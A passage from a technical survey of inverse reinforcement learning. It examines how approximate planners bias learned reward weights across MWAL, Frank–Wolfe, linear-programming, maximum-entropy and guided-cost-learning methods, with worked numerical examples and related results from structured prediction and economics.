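Syed's proof omits a factor of 4 when it converts g back into values. The theorem reserves two thirds of the remaining error budget for sampling error in the expert's feature counts. If those counts are exact, this reserve is enough to compensate for the missing factor in the examples above. With only the minimum number of demonstrations, the algorithm would need up to 16 times as many rounds for the published argument to hold. The missing factor doesn't change the solver's share of the error budget.

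The slow growth in k, which Syed and Schapire present as a major improvement over the projection method, makes MWAL's bound smaller only when there are many features. For k = 10 and ε = 0.5, the Frank–Wolfe analysis of the projection method gives a bound of 4,000 rounds, well below MWAL's 37,300. By these formulas, MWAL's bound becomes smaller at about 220 features.

### When a mismatch is an improvement

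The projection method keeps the learner from doing much better or much worse than the expert, so it copies a bad expert's faults. MWAL only limits how much worse the learner can do. Syed and Schapire compared the two in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method reproduced both figures, while MWAL kept the speed and had 0.5 collisions per second. Slowing down would have avoided more collisions, but the reward player could then have put all the weight on speed. Another expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection method copied this behavior, while MWAL drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road.

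In both cases, MWAL's feature counts differ from the expert's because MWAL's policy is better. A gap in the counts is therefore not by itself a sign of solver error in MWAL.

The improvement depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who doesn't know can include both the feature and its negative. The reward player can then penalize a surplus as well as a deficit, and Syed proves that the optimal policy matches the expert's count for that feature exactly. If the designer does this for every feature, v* is zero and each of the learner's feature counts is guaranteed to be within ε of the expert's, in both directions. Going from ten features to twenty raises the number of rounds only from 37,300 to about 48,500.

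### What the game guarantees about the weights

In the Frank–Wolfe paper, Zahavy and colleagues distinguish apprenticeship learning from inverse reinforcement learning. The first is the problem of finding a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under all allowed weights. The second is the problem of finding weights under which no policy beats the expert by much. Syed's proof covers both, although he states only the result for policies. The result for weights is that no policy beats the expert by more than v* + ε under the average of MWAL's weights over all rounds.

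This guarantee can be empty. If the designer includes the negative of every feature, MWAL's equal starting weights cancel out, giving zero reward everywhere, which trivially passes this test.

Even informative weights may not reproduce the expert's feature counts. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, needed weights because their rewards depend on a context, such as a patient's age, and the learner has to act in contexts it has never seen. They minimise the largest amount by which any policy's value exceeds the expert's under the learned reward. They note in their proof that this gap can be zero even when an optimal policy's feature counts differ from the expert's, because the two policies can have equal value. Retraining on the learned reward may then return either policy.

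In the two-action example, 1,000 rounds of MWAL give weights of about (0.505, 0.495). The mixture is almost identical to the expert, but A's value is only 0.14 higher than B's. Retraining with a tolerance of 0.2 could therefore return B.

Syed gives a condition under which the last policy alone is as good as the whole mixture, provided that the solver is exact and T is large enough. The policy that maximises its smallest lead over the expert, then its next smallest, and so on, must have a different lead on each feature. A learner that only matches the expert has a lead of zero on every feature, so the result doesn't cover it when there are two or more features.

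### One linear program in place of the loop

MWAL still solves a planning problem in every round. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced all the rounds with one linear program. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. They can't be negative, and for every state they must satisfy

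Σ_a x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} x(s′, a)·P(s | s′, a)

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. Any x that meets these conditions corresponds to a policy that chooses a in s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_a x(s, a). Feature counts are linear in x, so the program can directly maximise the smallest lead over the expert. If it stops within ε of the best lead and x still meets the conditions, the guarantee weakens by at most ε.

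The same variables also convert a mixed policy into an ordinary one. Averaging the components' x, weighted by the mixing probabilities, gives a single policy with the same feature counts and no random choice at the start.

Syed and colleagues timed the methods on gridworlds until each reached 95 per cent of the expert's value. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds and MWAL with value iteration took 2,321. The advantage was smaller on larger grids. With 64 features, the linear program was 5.1 times as fast as MWAL on a 128 by 128 grid, where it took 80 seconds, but only 3.2 times as fast on a 256 by 256 grid, where it took 589 seconds. The linear program for the 256 by 256 grid has about 262,000 variables. The worst-case time for a typical linear-programming solver grows as the 3.5th power of the problem's size, so four times as many states could take 128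 times as long.

The program also requires every transition probability, whereas MWAL can use a solver that learns from a simulator. The program therefore removes the nested loop mainly on problems small enough for value iteration, where solver error was already easy to control.

It also did worse than MWAL with imperfect experts. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the others, and scored the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of weights:

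| Expert is optimal for | Expert | MWAL | Linear program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee. But no policy can beat the fast expert on speed, so v* is zero. Every policy that matches the expert's speed and is no worse on the other features is therefore an optimal solution to the linear program.

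### Inexact steps in the Frank–Wolfe reading

Zahavy and colleagues interpret the projection method as Frank–Wolfe optimisation, which allows Frank–Wolfe theory to be applied to it. The achievable feature counts form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. Finding the point nearest to μ_E directly could require listing exponentially many corners, which Frank–Wolfe steps avoid. An approximate planner corresponds to an inexact Frank–Wolfe step.

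Freund and Grigas (2013), in *New Analysis and Results for the Frank-Wolfe Method*, proved that if every step is within δ of the best, the objective ends within δ of its minimum, plus a term that goes to zero. When the objective is half the squared distance, the final distance is at most √(2δ). The stall bound is slightly tighter here, at √δ on the same scale.

It also shows how errors from different rounds combine: the bound contains their weighted average. With a standard step size, a round's weight grows roughly in proportion to its number, so the first tenth of the rounds has about 1 per cent of the total weight. A designer with limited computing time can therefore solve the early rounds less accurately than the later ones. MWAL's bound weights all rounds equally, so it gives no reason to favour later rounds in this way.

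The survey *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) notes that the 1/n tolerance schedule described earlier also restores the convergence rate of the exact method. This tolerance applies to the unscaled weights μ_E − μ̄. If the weights are scaled to length 1 before they reach the solver, the tolerance only has to shrink as 1/√n, provided the distance ‖μ_E − μ̄‖ also shrinks as 1/√n.

An error floor can remain even with exact planning, because the loop may also misestimate the mixture's feature counts, which puts an error in the gradient. *Robustness of the Frank-Wolfe Method under Inexact Oracles* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of minimising x²/2 between −1 and 1 with a gradient that is always off by δ/2 in the direction that favours moving away from zero. Frank-Wolfe solves every step exactly and still settles about δ/2 from the minimum.

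A solver with a relative guarantee avoids the floor from planning errors. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2013), in *An Affine Invariant Linear Convergence Analysis for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms*, showed that Frank-Wolfe still converges when each step achieves at least a fixed fraction ν of the best possible improvement. For the projection method, the shortfall is then at most (1 − ν) times the current distance, so it shrinks as the mixture approaches the expert. By the stall bound, the number of rounds grows by a factor of at most 1/ν², which is four for a solver that always achieves half the possible improvement. A solver stuck in a local optimum, like the one in the stalled loop, can't meet this condition for any positive ν.

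## From 2008: reward weights as the solution of a maximum-entropy problem

Neither Abbeel and Ng's loop nor Syed and Schapire's game guarantees that a policy retrained on the final weights will reproduce the expert's feature counts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives weights that do guarantee this, provided the solver is exact and the retrained policy is soft-optimal. With an approximate solver, the loop stops when the approximate policy matches the expert's feature counts, so the weights compensate for the solver's errors. A better solver given the same weights can then fail to match those counts, even if the policy inside the loop matched them perfectly.

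### From matching constraints to weights

Ziebart and colleagues objected that many policies and mixtures can match the same feature counts. Suppose a driver can get to work by four routes, two of them with a toll, and pays the toll on half of all days. Using one toll route and one free route equally often fits this record, and so does using all four equally often. To choose among such candidates, they applied the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data. For a distribution p over paths ζ, the entropy is

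H(p) = −Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ)

Entropy is highest when all routes are equally likely, so in this example the principle gives each route a probability of one quarter. Any other distribution would favor some routes over others without evidence from the toll record.

Write f(ζ) for the feature counts of a single path, and assume for now that actions have predictable results. The task is to maximise H(p) while the probabilities add up to 1 and the expected counts Σ p(ζ)f(ζ) equal μ_E. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number to each constraint and looks for a stationary point of

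Λ = H(p) + w·(Σ p(ζ)f(ζ) − μ_E) + c·(Σ p(ζ) − 1)

The derivative with respect to p(ζ) is −log p(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + c. Setting it to zero gives

p_w(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ζ))

The multipliers w now serve as reward weights. Paths with equal total reward w·f(ζ) are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. As Osa and colleagues point out, the linear form of the reward follows from the matching constraint. Each weight w_i is also the rate at which the highest achievable entropy falls as the required count of feature i rises.

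Substituting p_w back into Λ leaves a function of the weights alone, the dual, which the outer loop has to minimise:

g(w) = log Z(w) − w·μ_E

Its negative is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so the same weights also make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

μ_E − μ(π_w)

where π_w is the soft-optimal policy for w. The update therefore raises the weight of any feature that the expert accumulates more of than the learner, as in the older loops. The log-likelihood is concave, so small steps uphill lead to the global maximum. There the gradient is zero and the feature counts match. A single randomised policy does what Abbeel and Ng needed a mixture for, and because only one policy is soft-optimal for given weights, exact retraining returns the same one.

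If the expert always takes the best path, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so no finite weights maximize it.

### Approximations in the original method

When actions have random results, the probability of a path depends on luck as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(w·f(ζ)) by the transition probabilities, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Their formula makes an action's probability proportional to the expected exponential of the reward that follows, which favours gambles. Suppose one road brings a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability and another always brings 0. The expected exponentials are about 3.8 and 1, so the formula gives the risky road a probability of 0.79, although both roads have the same expected reward.

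A later version of the method replaces the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what has happened so far. It gives each road a probability of one half. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the dual for this version:

g(w) = max over π of [ H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ_E) ]

For any fixed policy, the expression in brackets is linear in w. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so any local minimum of the outer problem is still a global minimum, and the gradient formula stays the same.

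The 2008 solver is approximate even on a road map without randomness, because paths can be of any length and the algorithm stops each of its two passes after a large fixed number of steps. The first pass works backwards like value iteration, with a sum of exponentials in place of the maximum, to compute the probability of each action in each state. The second works forwards from the starting state to compute how often the policy visits each state.

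In their experiment, Ziebart and colleagues saved more time by summing only over a class of reasonably good paths. Leaving out paths can change the learned weights. Suppose a driver takes a scenic road on 80 per cent of trips, two ordinary roads are also available, and the only feature is 1 for the scenic road and 0 for the others. The exact policy takes the scenic road with probability e^w/(e^w + 2), so matching the driver requires w = ln 8 = 2.08. If the class omits one ordinary road, the probability becomes e^w/(e^w + 1) and the learned weight is w = ln 4 = 1.39. With that weight and all three roads, the exact policy takes the scenic road on only 67 per cent of trips.

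The experiment used more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3 per cent for a maximum-margin method and 77.3 per cent for a model that bases each action's probability on the cost of the best route after it.

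They also gave the third model's learned weights to an ordinary planner, which returns the route with the highest total reward. The score rose slightly, to 77.7 per cent, so in this one case changing the solver after training did little harm. But this score can't reveal errors in the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight leaves the planner's route unchanged. Their other measure, the log-probability of the real routes, does depend on scale, but they computed it only for models paired with their own solver.

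### One choice of route, two solvers

Suppose the expert is a driver who makes one choice per trip, between a long route and a short one, and takes the long one 80 per cent of the time. The only feature is 1 for the long route and 0 for the short one, and its reward weight is w. The exact soft-optimal policy takes the long route with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where σ is the logistic function. Matching the expert requires σ(w) = 0.8, so w = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

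Suppose the long route earns its reward evenly over ten road segments, and the solver plans only five segments ahead. The solver then counts only half the reward and takes the long route with probability σ(w/2). If the loop starts at the correct weight, this policy takes the long route 67 per cent of the time. The outer loop computes a gap of 0.13 and raises the weight until σ(w/2) = 0.8, at w = 2.773, which is twice the correct value.

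| Solver in training | Learned weight | Solver in deployment | Share of long routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 1.386 | Exact | 0.80 |
| Exact | 1.386 | Approximate | 0.67 |
| Approximate | 2.773 | Approximate | 0.80 |
| Approximate | 2.773 | Exact | 0.94 |

In general, an approximate solver returns a policy π̃_w instead of π_w, so the outer loop uses μ_E − μ(π̃_w) as its gradient. The gradient bias is μ(π_w) − μ(π̃_w). When the loop stops, μ(π̃_w) equals μ_E, so the bias at that point is exactly the mismatch that would result from retraining a policy on the final weights with an exact solver. In the example it is 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14. This mismatch doesn't appear in the training records, because they cover only the approximate solver's policy, which matches the expert, but solving once more with the final weights and a more accurate solver would reveal it.

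Using the same solver in deployment preserves the match only if the solver makes the same error there. Suppose another long route earns the same reward per segment but has only four segments, so the five-segment planner handles it correctly. Under the correct weight, the driver would take this route with probability σ(0.4 × 1.386) = 0.64, whereas the weight from approximate training gives 0.75, so the correct weight is now better for both solvers.

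The error in this example affects only the scale of the reward, but other solvers can create preferences that the expert doesn't have. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one that bases each action's probability on the cost of the best route after it. In their illustration, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share a first segment. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The other model divides the probability equally between the two initial actions, so the separate path gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

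Suppose the expert uses all three paths equally often, and the loop trains with the second model and a single feature that marks the separate path. The loop has to give this feature a weight of −ln 2 ≈ −0.69 to bring the separate path's share down from a half to a third. With this weight, the exact soft-optimal policy uses the separate path 20 per cent of the time and an ordinary planner never uses it, even though the expert was indifferent among the three paths.

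### A bound on the feature counts

In the two-action example from the beginning, a policy within one per cent of the best value had completely different feature counts. Entropy in the objective prevents this. Let J(p) = w·Σ p(ζ)f(ζ) + H(p), which has its maximum, log Z(w), at p_w. For any other distribution p,

J(p_w) − J(p) = log Z(w) − Σ p(ζ) w·f(ζ) + Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ) = Σ p(ζ) log( p(ζ)/p_w(ζ) )

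The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_w to p, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If a solver falls short of the best value by δ, the divergence is exactly δ. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in the probability of any event to √(δ/2). If D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two paths, it follows that

‖μ(π̃_w) − μ(π_w)‖ ≤ D·√(δ/2)

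At the end of approximate training in the route example, the best achievable J is log(1 + 16) = 2.833 and the solver's policy achieves 2.718, so δ = 0.115. The bound is 0.24 and the actual error is 0.14. If the solver included 99 per cent of the reward, the error would be 0.0022 and the bound 0.0028. The bound stays close to the error as the error shrinks, so the square root is not the result of a loose proof.

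The protection depends on how heavily the objective weights entropy. If the objective multiplies H by a temperature τ, the bound becomes D·√(δ/(2τ)). In the two-action example, D is about 14, so with τ = 1 a solver with a tolerance of 0.1 returns counts within about 3 of the soft-optimal policy's. With τ = 0.001, the soft-optimal policy almost always chooses A, and "always B" is again within 0.1 of the best value.

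*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) applies the discounted form of the identity to the expert. If the expert visits every state with positive probability and is within ε of optimal under a learned reward, the soft-optimal policy for that reward has action probabilities within order √ε of the expert's in every state. The paper's method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to find such a reward but, because of the square root, on the order of 1/ε⁴ to bring the retrained policy within ε of the expert.

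They also bound the difference in any feature count by 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference in action probabilities, for features of absolute value at most 1. This factor is 20,000 when γ = 0.99, so although the square-root rule describes how the error shrinks, the constant can make the guarantee useless on long tasks.

### A bound on the weights

The dual gives a bound on the likelihood lost through approximate training. Since g(v) is a maximum over policies, it is at least H(π̃) + v·(μ(π̃) − μ_E) for any weights v and any policy π̃. When the loop stops, the approximate policy matches the expert's feature counts, so this lower bound is H(π̃) for every v. At the final weights, g is exactly H(π̃) + δ, so no other weights can improve the average log-likelihood by more than δ. In the route example, the average log-likelihood is −0.615 with the learned weight and −0.500 with the correct one,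 a loss of 0.115, which equals δ.

Weights that are far apart can have nearly the same likelihood. The curvature of the log-likelihood in any direction is the variance of the features in that direction under the soft-optimal policy, and a driver who takes the long route 99 per cent of the time produces little variance. The correct weight is then 4.6 and the five-segment planner leads to 9.2, but exact retraining gives a share of 99.99 per cent. This is about one percentage point from the expert's share, so a test on the same road would barely reveal that the weight is twice what it should be.

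A ridge penalty adds curvature by subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖² from the log-likelihood. Let w* be the penalised solution with an exact solver and ŵ the weights at which the approximate loop stops. They satisfy

μ_E − μ(π_w*) − λw* = 0 and μ_E − μ(π̃_ŵ) − λŵ = 0

Subtracting one from the other gives

λ(ŵ − w*) = [μ(π_w*) − μ(π_ŵ)] + [μ(π_ŵ) − μ(π̃_ŵ)]

Now take the inner product of both sides with ŵ − w*. The first bracket contributes zero or less, because log Z is convex. The second bracket is the gradient bias at ŵ. If its length is at most b, it contributes at most b‖ŵ − w*‖, and therefore

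‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ b/λ

With the penalty, even the exact solution w* no longer matches the expert. In the route example with λ = 0.1, exact training gives a weight of 0.90, and the resulting policy takes the long route 71 per cent of the time. Approximate training gives a weight of 1.36, well within the bound, which allows a difference of 1.3. Exact retraining with the weight of 1.36 takes the long route 79.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly like the expert. A good result on retraining does not prove that the solver was accurate, because here the penalty made the weight too small, the solver made it too large, and the two errors happened to cancel.

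Osa and colleagues describe a method that learns from both failed and successful demonstrations, using a ridge penalty and lowering λ in stages. According to the bound, the weights can drift further with each reduction in λ unless the solver also becomes more accurate.

Without a penalty, the learned weight may grow without limit. Suppose the solver's policy explores by choosing at random 30 per cent of the time and follows σ(w) otherwise. Its share of long routes is 0.15 + 0.7σ(w), which never reaches 0.85. If the expert takes the long route 90 per cent of the time, the gap stays above 0.05 and every update raises the weight, although the correct weight is only 2.2. Any ridge penalty stops this growth. Ziebart and colleagues used an update that acts somewhat like an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. An ℓ1 penalty of strength β allows a gap of up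 to β in each feature, so here it keeps the weight finite only if β is above 0.05.

### Failures in structured prediction

The same nested loop appears in structured prediction, where a program labels many linked parts of an input at once, such as the words of a sentence. The program scores each complete labelling by a weighted sum of features and searches for the one with the highest score. A training rule called the structured perceptron then adds the features of the correct labelling to the weights and subtracts those of the predicted one. In *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (2007), Kulesza and Pereira constructed two small problems that can be learned with exact search but not with approximate search.

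In one example problem, three nodes form a triangle, and each pair of nodes has one possible label in common. A labelling earns points when two nodes agree, and only one pair can agree at a time. The inputs are (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4), with one number for each pair, and the correct answer makes the pair with the largest number agree. With all weights equal to 1, exact search is always right. The approximate search solves a linear program that also allows a node to be split equally between its labels. Its score is guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times the true maximum. But on (4, 3, 3) it prefers the split answer, which scores (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5, to the correct one, which scores 4.

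No other weights help, because the correct pair comes first on all three inputs only if each weight is more than three quarters of every other. The half-and-half answer then scores more than 4.25 times the correct pair's weight, while the correct answer scores only 4 times that weight. An approximation guarantee for the solver therefore doesn't ensure that there are working weights for the outer loop to find.

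In the other problem, suitable weights exist but the loop moves away from them. The solver is loopy belief propagation, which passes messages between neighbouring nodes until the messages settle. On one network of four nodes, the right label depends on the sign of α + β, where α and β are the scores of two kinds of node, but belief propagation in effect uses α + 1.089β. The weights (1, −1) make belief propagation label both of two training examples correctly. However, each pass of the perceptron changes the weights by (−0.05, 0.05), which is the opposite direction, and training never ends. After each pass, exact search with the current weights would label both examples correctly. This reverses the route example, where the approximate policy matched and the exact one did not.

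Kulesza and Pereira also proved that if some weights make the linear-programming search correct by a clear margin on every example, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes. The standard proof needs a search that returns the best answer from some fixed set, and the linear program does this because it finds the true maximum over a set enlarged by the fractional answers. The taxi experiment has the same advantage because its restricted class of paths defines a smaller problem that the algorithm solves properly. Ziebart and colleagues note that the restriction keeps the optimisation convex. A solver that stops at the nearest local optimum gives no such guarantee.

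### When the wrong parameters predict better

The approximate/approximate row of the route table has a counterpart in statistics. Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*, studied Markov random fields, models in which each variable depends directly on its neighbours. The task is to fit the model's parameters to samples, then use the fitted model to remove noise from a new observation. Both steps require the probabilities of individual variables, which take too long to compute exactly on large networks with loops. Wainwright used the same convex approximation for both steps.

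He proved that the fitted parameters generally converge to wrong values, even with unlimited data. The fitting step picks the parameters at which the approximate probabilities equal the observed ones, much as the outer loop picks the weight at which the approximate policy matches the expert's feature counts. If the new observation is pure noise, the best prediction depends only on those probabilities, and the errors of the two steps cancel exactly. The true parameters would predict worse with the same approximation because they would yield the wrong probabilities. If the observation has almost no noise, the model has little effect on the prediction.

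Between these extremes, the cancellation is partial. Wainwright tested it on a grid of 64 nodes, with signal strength from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a perfect observation). Up to a strength of about 0.40, the wrong parameters gave a smaller prediction error than the true ones. Above that, the true parameters were slightly better. A new observation changes the solver's problem, as a new road does in the route example. In both cases, the benefit of matching errors shrinks as the new problem differs more from the one used in training.

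Using the same approximation for both steps also isn't enough if the approximation is unstable. Wainwright's bound requires the output of his convex method to change gradually with its input, and ordinary belief propagation lacks this property. When he used belief propagation for both steps on strongly linked variables, its error was up to 50 per cent above the best possible, and in some settings it did worse than a model that ignored the links. The large errors coincided with the appearance of several stable solutions, and the algorithm can jump between them.

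### Loose tolerances in demand estimation

Economists also use nested loops to infer preferences from choices. Osa and colleagues note that work on "structural estimation" in economics derived the same soft-optimal policies by adding random shocks to otherwise optimal decisions. Dubé, Fox and Su (2012), in *Improving the Numerical Performance of … Demand Estimation*, measured how an inaccurate inner loop affects estimates of consumer demand.

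In the problem Dubé and colleagues studied, the outer loop searches for taste parameters, such as how strongly buyers react to price. For each guess, the inner loop finds the unobserved appeal each product would need to explain its actual market share. It repeats an update until two successive results differ by less than a tolerance. Each repetition multiplies the worst-case error by at most some factor L below 1, as value iteration does with γ. Dubé and colleagues showed that the error in the outer objective and its gradient is of order L/(1 − L) times the tolerance, a factor of 99 when L = 0.99. Their upper bound on the resulting error in the parameters involves a square root, and collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

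They ran the search with different tolerances, from 100 starting points on one simulated data set and from 50 on a standard breakfast cereal data set. They estimated the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by one per cent. Its true value in the simulation was −5.68.

| Inner tolerance | Outer tolerance | Simulated: runs that converged | Simulated: mean elasticity | Cereal: runs that converged | Cereal: mean elasticity |
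| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0% | −7.24 | 0% | −3.82 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 54% | −7.49 | 76% | −3.69 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 95% | −5.77 | 100% | −7.43 |

Loose inner tolerances made buyers appear too sensitive to price in the simulation, but in the cereal data they made buyers appear about half as sensitive as the accurate solution implied. A researcher therefore couldn't assume the error's direction and correct for it. Consistent results from repeated searches could also mislead. With both tolerances loose, the cereal estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.07 across starting points, although none of the runs came close to the best solution.

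Here the inner error made the gradient unreliable, so the outer search couldn't confirm that it had reached a minimum, whereas in the route example a steady error led the loop to a definite wrong weight. Loosening the outer tolerance made the software report success at points that were not minima. Dubé and colleagues also warn against alternating between loose and tight inner tolerances according to the size of the last step, because each switch changes the objective and can keep the search from converging. The Frank–Wolfe schedules in the previous sections avoid this because they only tighten the tolerance.

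They preferred to remove the inner loop by treating its equations as constraints in one large optimisation. In the simulations where the inner loop converged most slowly, this took 12 minutes on average, compared with five hours for the nested search with tight tolerances. Both methods gave almost identical estimates. Both remedies were possible because the inner equations had a single solution, which more iterations would always approach.

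## 2012–2023: planners for problems too large to solve exactly

A solver may not find the best policy for a torque-controlled robot arm even with unlimited iterations, and a worldwide road map is too large to solve exactly again and again. From 2012 onwards, researchers replaced the exact solver by expanding the reward around the demonstrations, sampling trajectories from a partly trained policy, planning carefully for only a few steps, or shortening the planning horizon. Each replacement affects the learned weights differently, and a reward that works with one planner can fail with another.

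### Expanding the reward around the demonstrations

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, took the solver out of the loop. They kept the maximum-entropy model, but with continuous actions its normalising sum becomes an integral, which is intractable in high dimensions. They replaced r(u), the total reward of an action sequence u, with its second-order Taylor expansion around each demonstration, which makes the integral Gaussian and gives the log-likelihood

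½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

Here g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and d is the number of action variables. The first term penalises a slope at the demonstration, and the second favours strong curvature. The best reward therefore places each demonstration near the top of a steep local peak.

The expert only needs to be locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. An exact solver would find the better route, and the outer loop would then lower the weights of the features that make it better, even if the driver just hadn't thought of it. The local expansion avoids this error because it doesn't include distant routes. For the same reason, the learned reward can have a much higher peak elsewhere.

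Suppose a driver chooses a position on a two-lane road. Each lane has one feature, equal to 1 − u²/2 at a distance u from the lane's centre and zero further out. The driver uses the left lane on 80 per cent of trips, with a variance of 0.1 around its centre, and the right lane on 20 per cent, with a variance of 0.05. The expansion sets each weight to one divided by the variance, so the left lane gets 10 and the right lane gets 20. These weights reflect how precisely the driver keeps to each lane but not how often the driver chooses it. Under these weights, the exact soft-optimal policy chooses the right lane about 15,600 times as often as the left. An exact maximum-entropy fit gives weights of about 11 and 10, and its policy chooses the left lane on 79 per cent of trips.

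Levine and Koltun's main test could have exposed such a failure, because they evaluated the learned rewards with a far better planner than the learning had used. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the true reward had a peak in the centre and four pits around it. They computed globally optimal paths under the learned reward from 32 new starting points and scored them under the true reward. Their method converged to the correct policy even when the examples were only locally optimal. The standard maximum-entropy method, run on a discretised version of the task, did not converge with such examples, however many it received. The examples' random starting points and the overlap between the 25 position features probably prevented the two-lane problem, because the curvature in one place constrained the reward nearby.

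They also learned driving styles, each from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for the human in held-out demonstrations, but the learned tailgater averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with 115.3 for the human.

A simpler local method became popular in studies of human movement. It picks the weights that come closest to satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum at the recorded trajectory. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, report that a very small amount of noise can lead this method to completely different weights, and that researchers who use it rarely check the recovered weights by solving the control problem again. Their alternative searches for weights and trajectories together. It keeps the trajectories as close as possible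 to the recordings while requiring them to satisfy the conditions exactly, much as Dubé and colleagues turned their inner equations into constraints. On a simulated reaching task with a two-joint arm, it matched the nested method's results 15 times as fast, even with a lot of noise. But the conditions hold at any stationary point, so a global planner might not return the same movement.

Other recent work reduces the solver's role or relaxes the assumption that the expert is optimal. Jabbari Asl and Uchibe (2025), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, solve the control problem only once, at the start, or not at all when they know how the controls enter the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires a known bound on how far each of several demonstrators falls short of optimal, and keeps only the rewards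 consistent with every bound. It also proves that a maximum-entropy fit to the same demonstrations can keep a constant error in cases where this set of rewards narrows to the right ones.

### Sampling from a policy that is still in training

Guided cost learning estimates the maximum-entropy model's normalising sum from samples. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, drew M trajectories τ from a policy with known probabilities q(τ) and used the average

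Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q corrects for the policy sampling some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is most accurate when q is proportional to exp(r), the soft-optimal policy's distribution, so Finn and colleagues trained the sampling policy towards it. In each round they collected a few trajectories, updated the reward using all the samples so far, and took one limited policy-improvement step under the new reward. The reward was a neural network, so there was no fixed list of features to match.

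The estimate goes wrong when the samples miss trajectories with high reward. Suppose three routes have scenery scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is w times the score. A driver takes the first route on 20 per cent of trips, the second on 80 per cent, and never the third. If the samples include only the first two routes, the fit requires e^w/(1 + e^w) = 0.8, so w = 1.39. With that weight, an exact soft-optimal policy takes the third route on 76 per cent of trips. An exact fit over all three routes gives w = −0.30, so omitting the third route changes the sign of the weight. The exact policy still takes the third route on 24 per cent of trips, because the scenery score alone can't represent the driver's avoidance of it.

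Training the sampling policy can correct this error. If the policy discovers the third route, its samples will include that route and the next updates will lower w. But if the policy-improvement step makes only local changes and never reaches the third route, the samples will contain no evidence against the high weight. Even a policy that takes the route with a probability of 1 per cent will miss it in 37 per cent of batches of 100 samples. The estimate of Z is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, so the reward appears to fit better than it does.

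If the demonstrations have a property that no sample shares, raising the reward for that property improves the objective without limit. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often with small batches, and prevented it by adding demonstrations to the samples.

They ran the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task the robot placed a plate in a dish rack, and in the other it poured almonds from one cup into another. They compared the policy trained inside the loop with a policy optimised afterwards for the learned reward:

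| Task | Policy from the loop | Policy optimised afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placing a plate | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 84.7% | 34% |

The pouring score is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. An earlier sampling method, which did not adapt its sampling policy, scored 10 per cent on pouring and never placed the plate correctly.

The gap on pouring may not come from solver error alone. Finn and colleagues ran the whole loop for each new cup position, so the reward could adapt to that position while the policy trained, whereas the second policy had to use a reward learned once. They suggested that the new position gave the loop more information about how the task varies. They also concluded that rewards for complex movements tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. For such tasks, they advised keeping the policy and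 discarding the reward, which works for imitation but gives up the usual reason for learning a reward. Later adversarial imitation methods also train the reward and the policy together.

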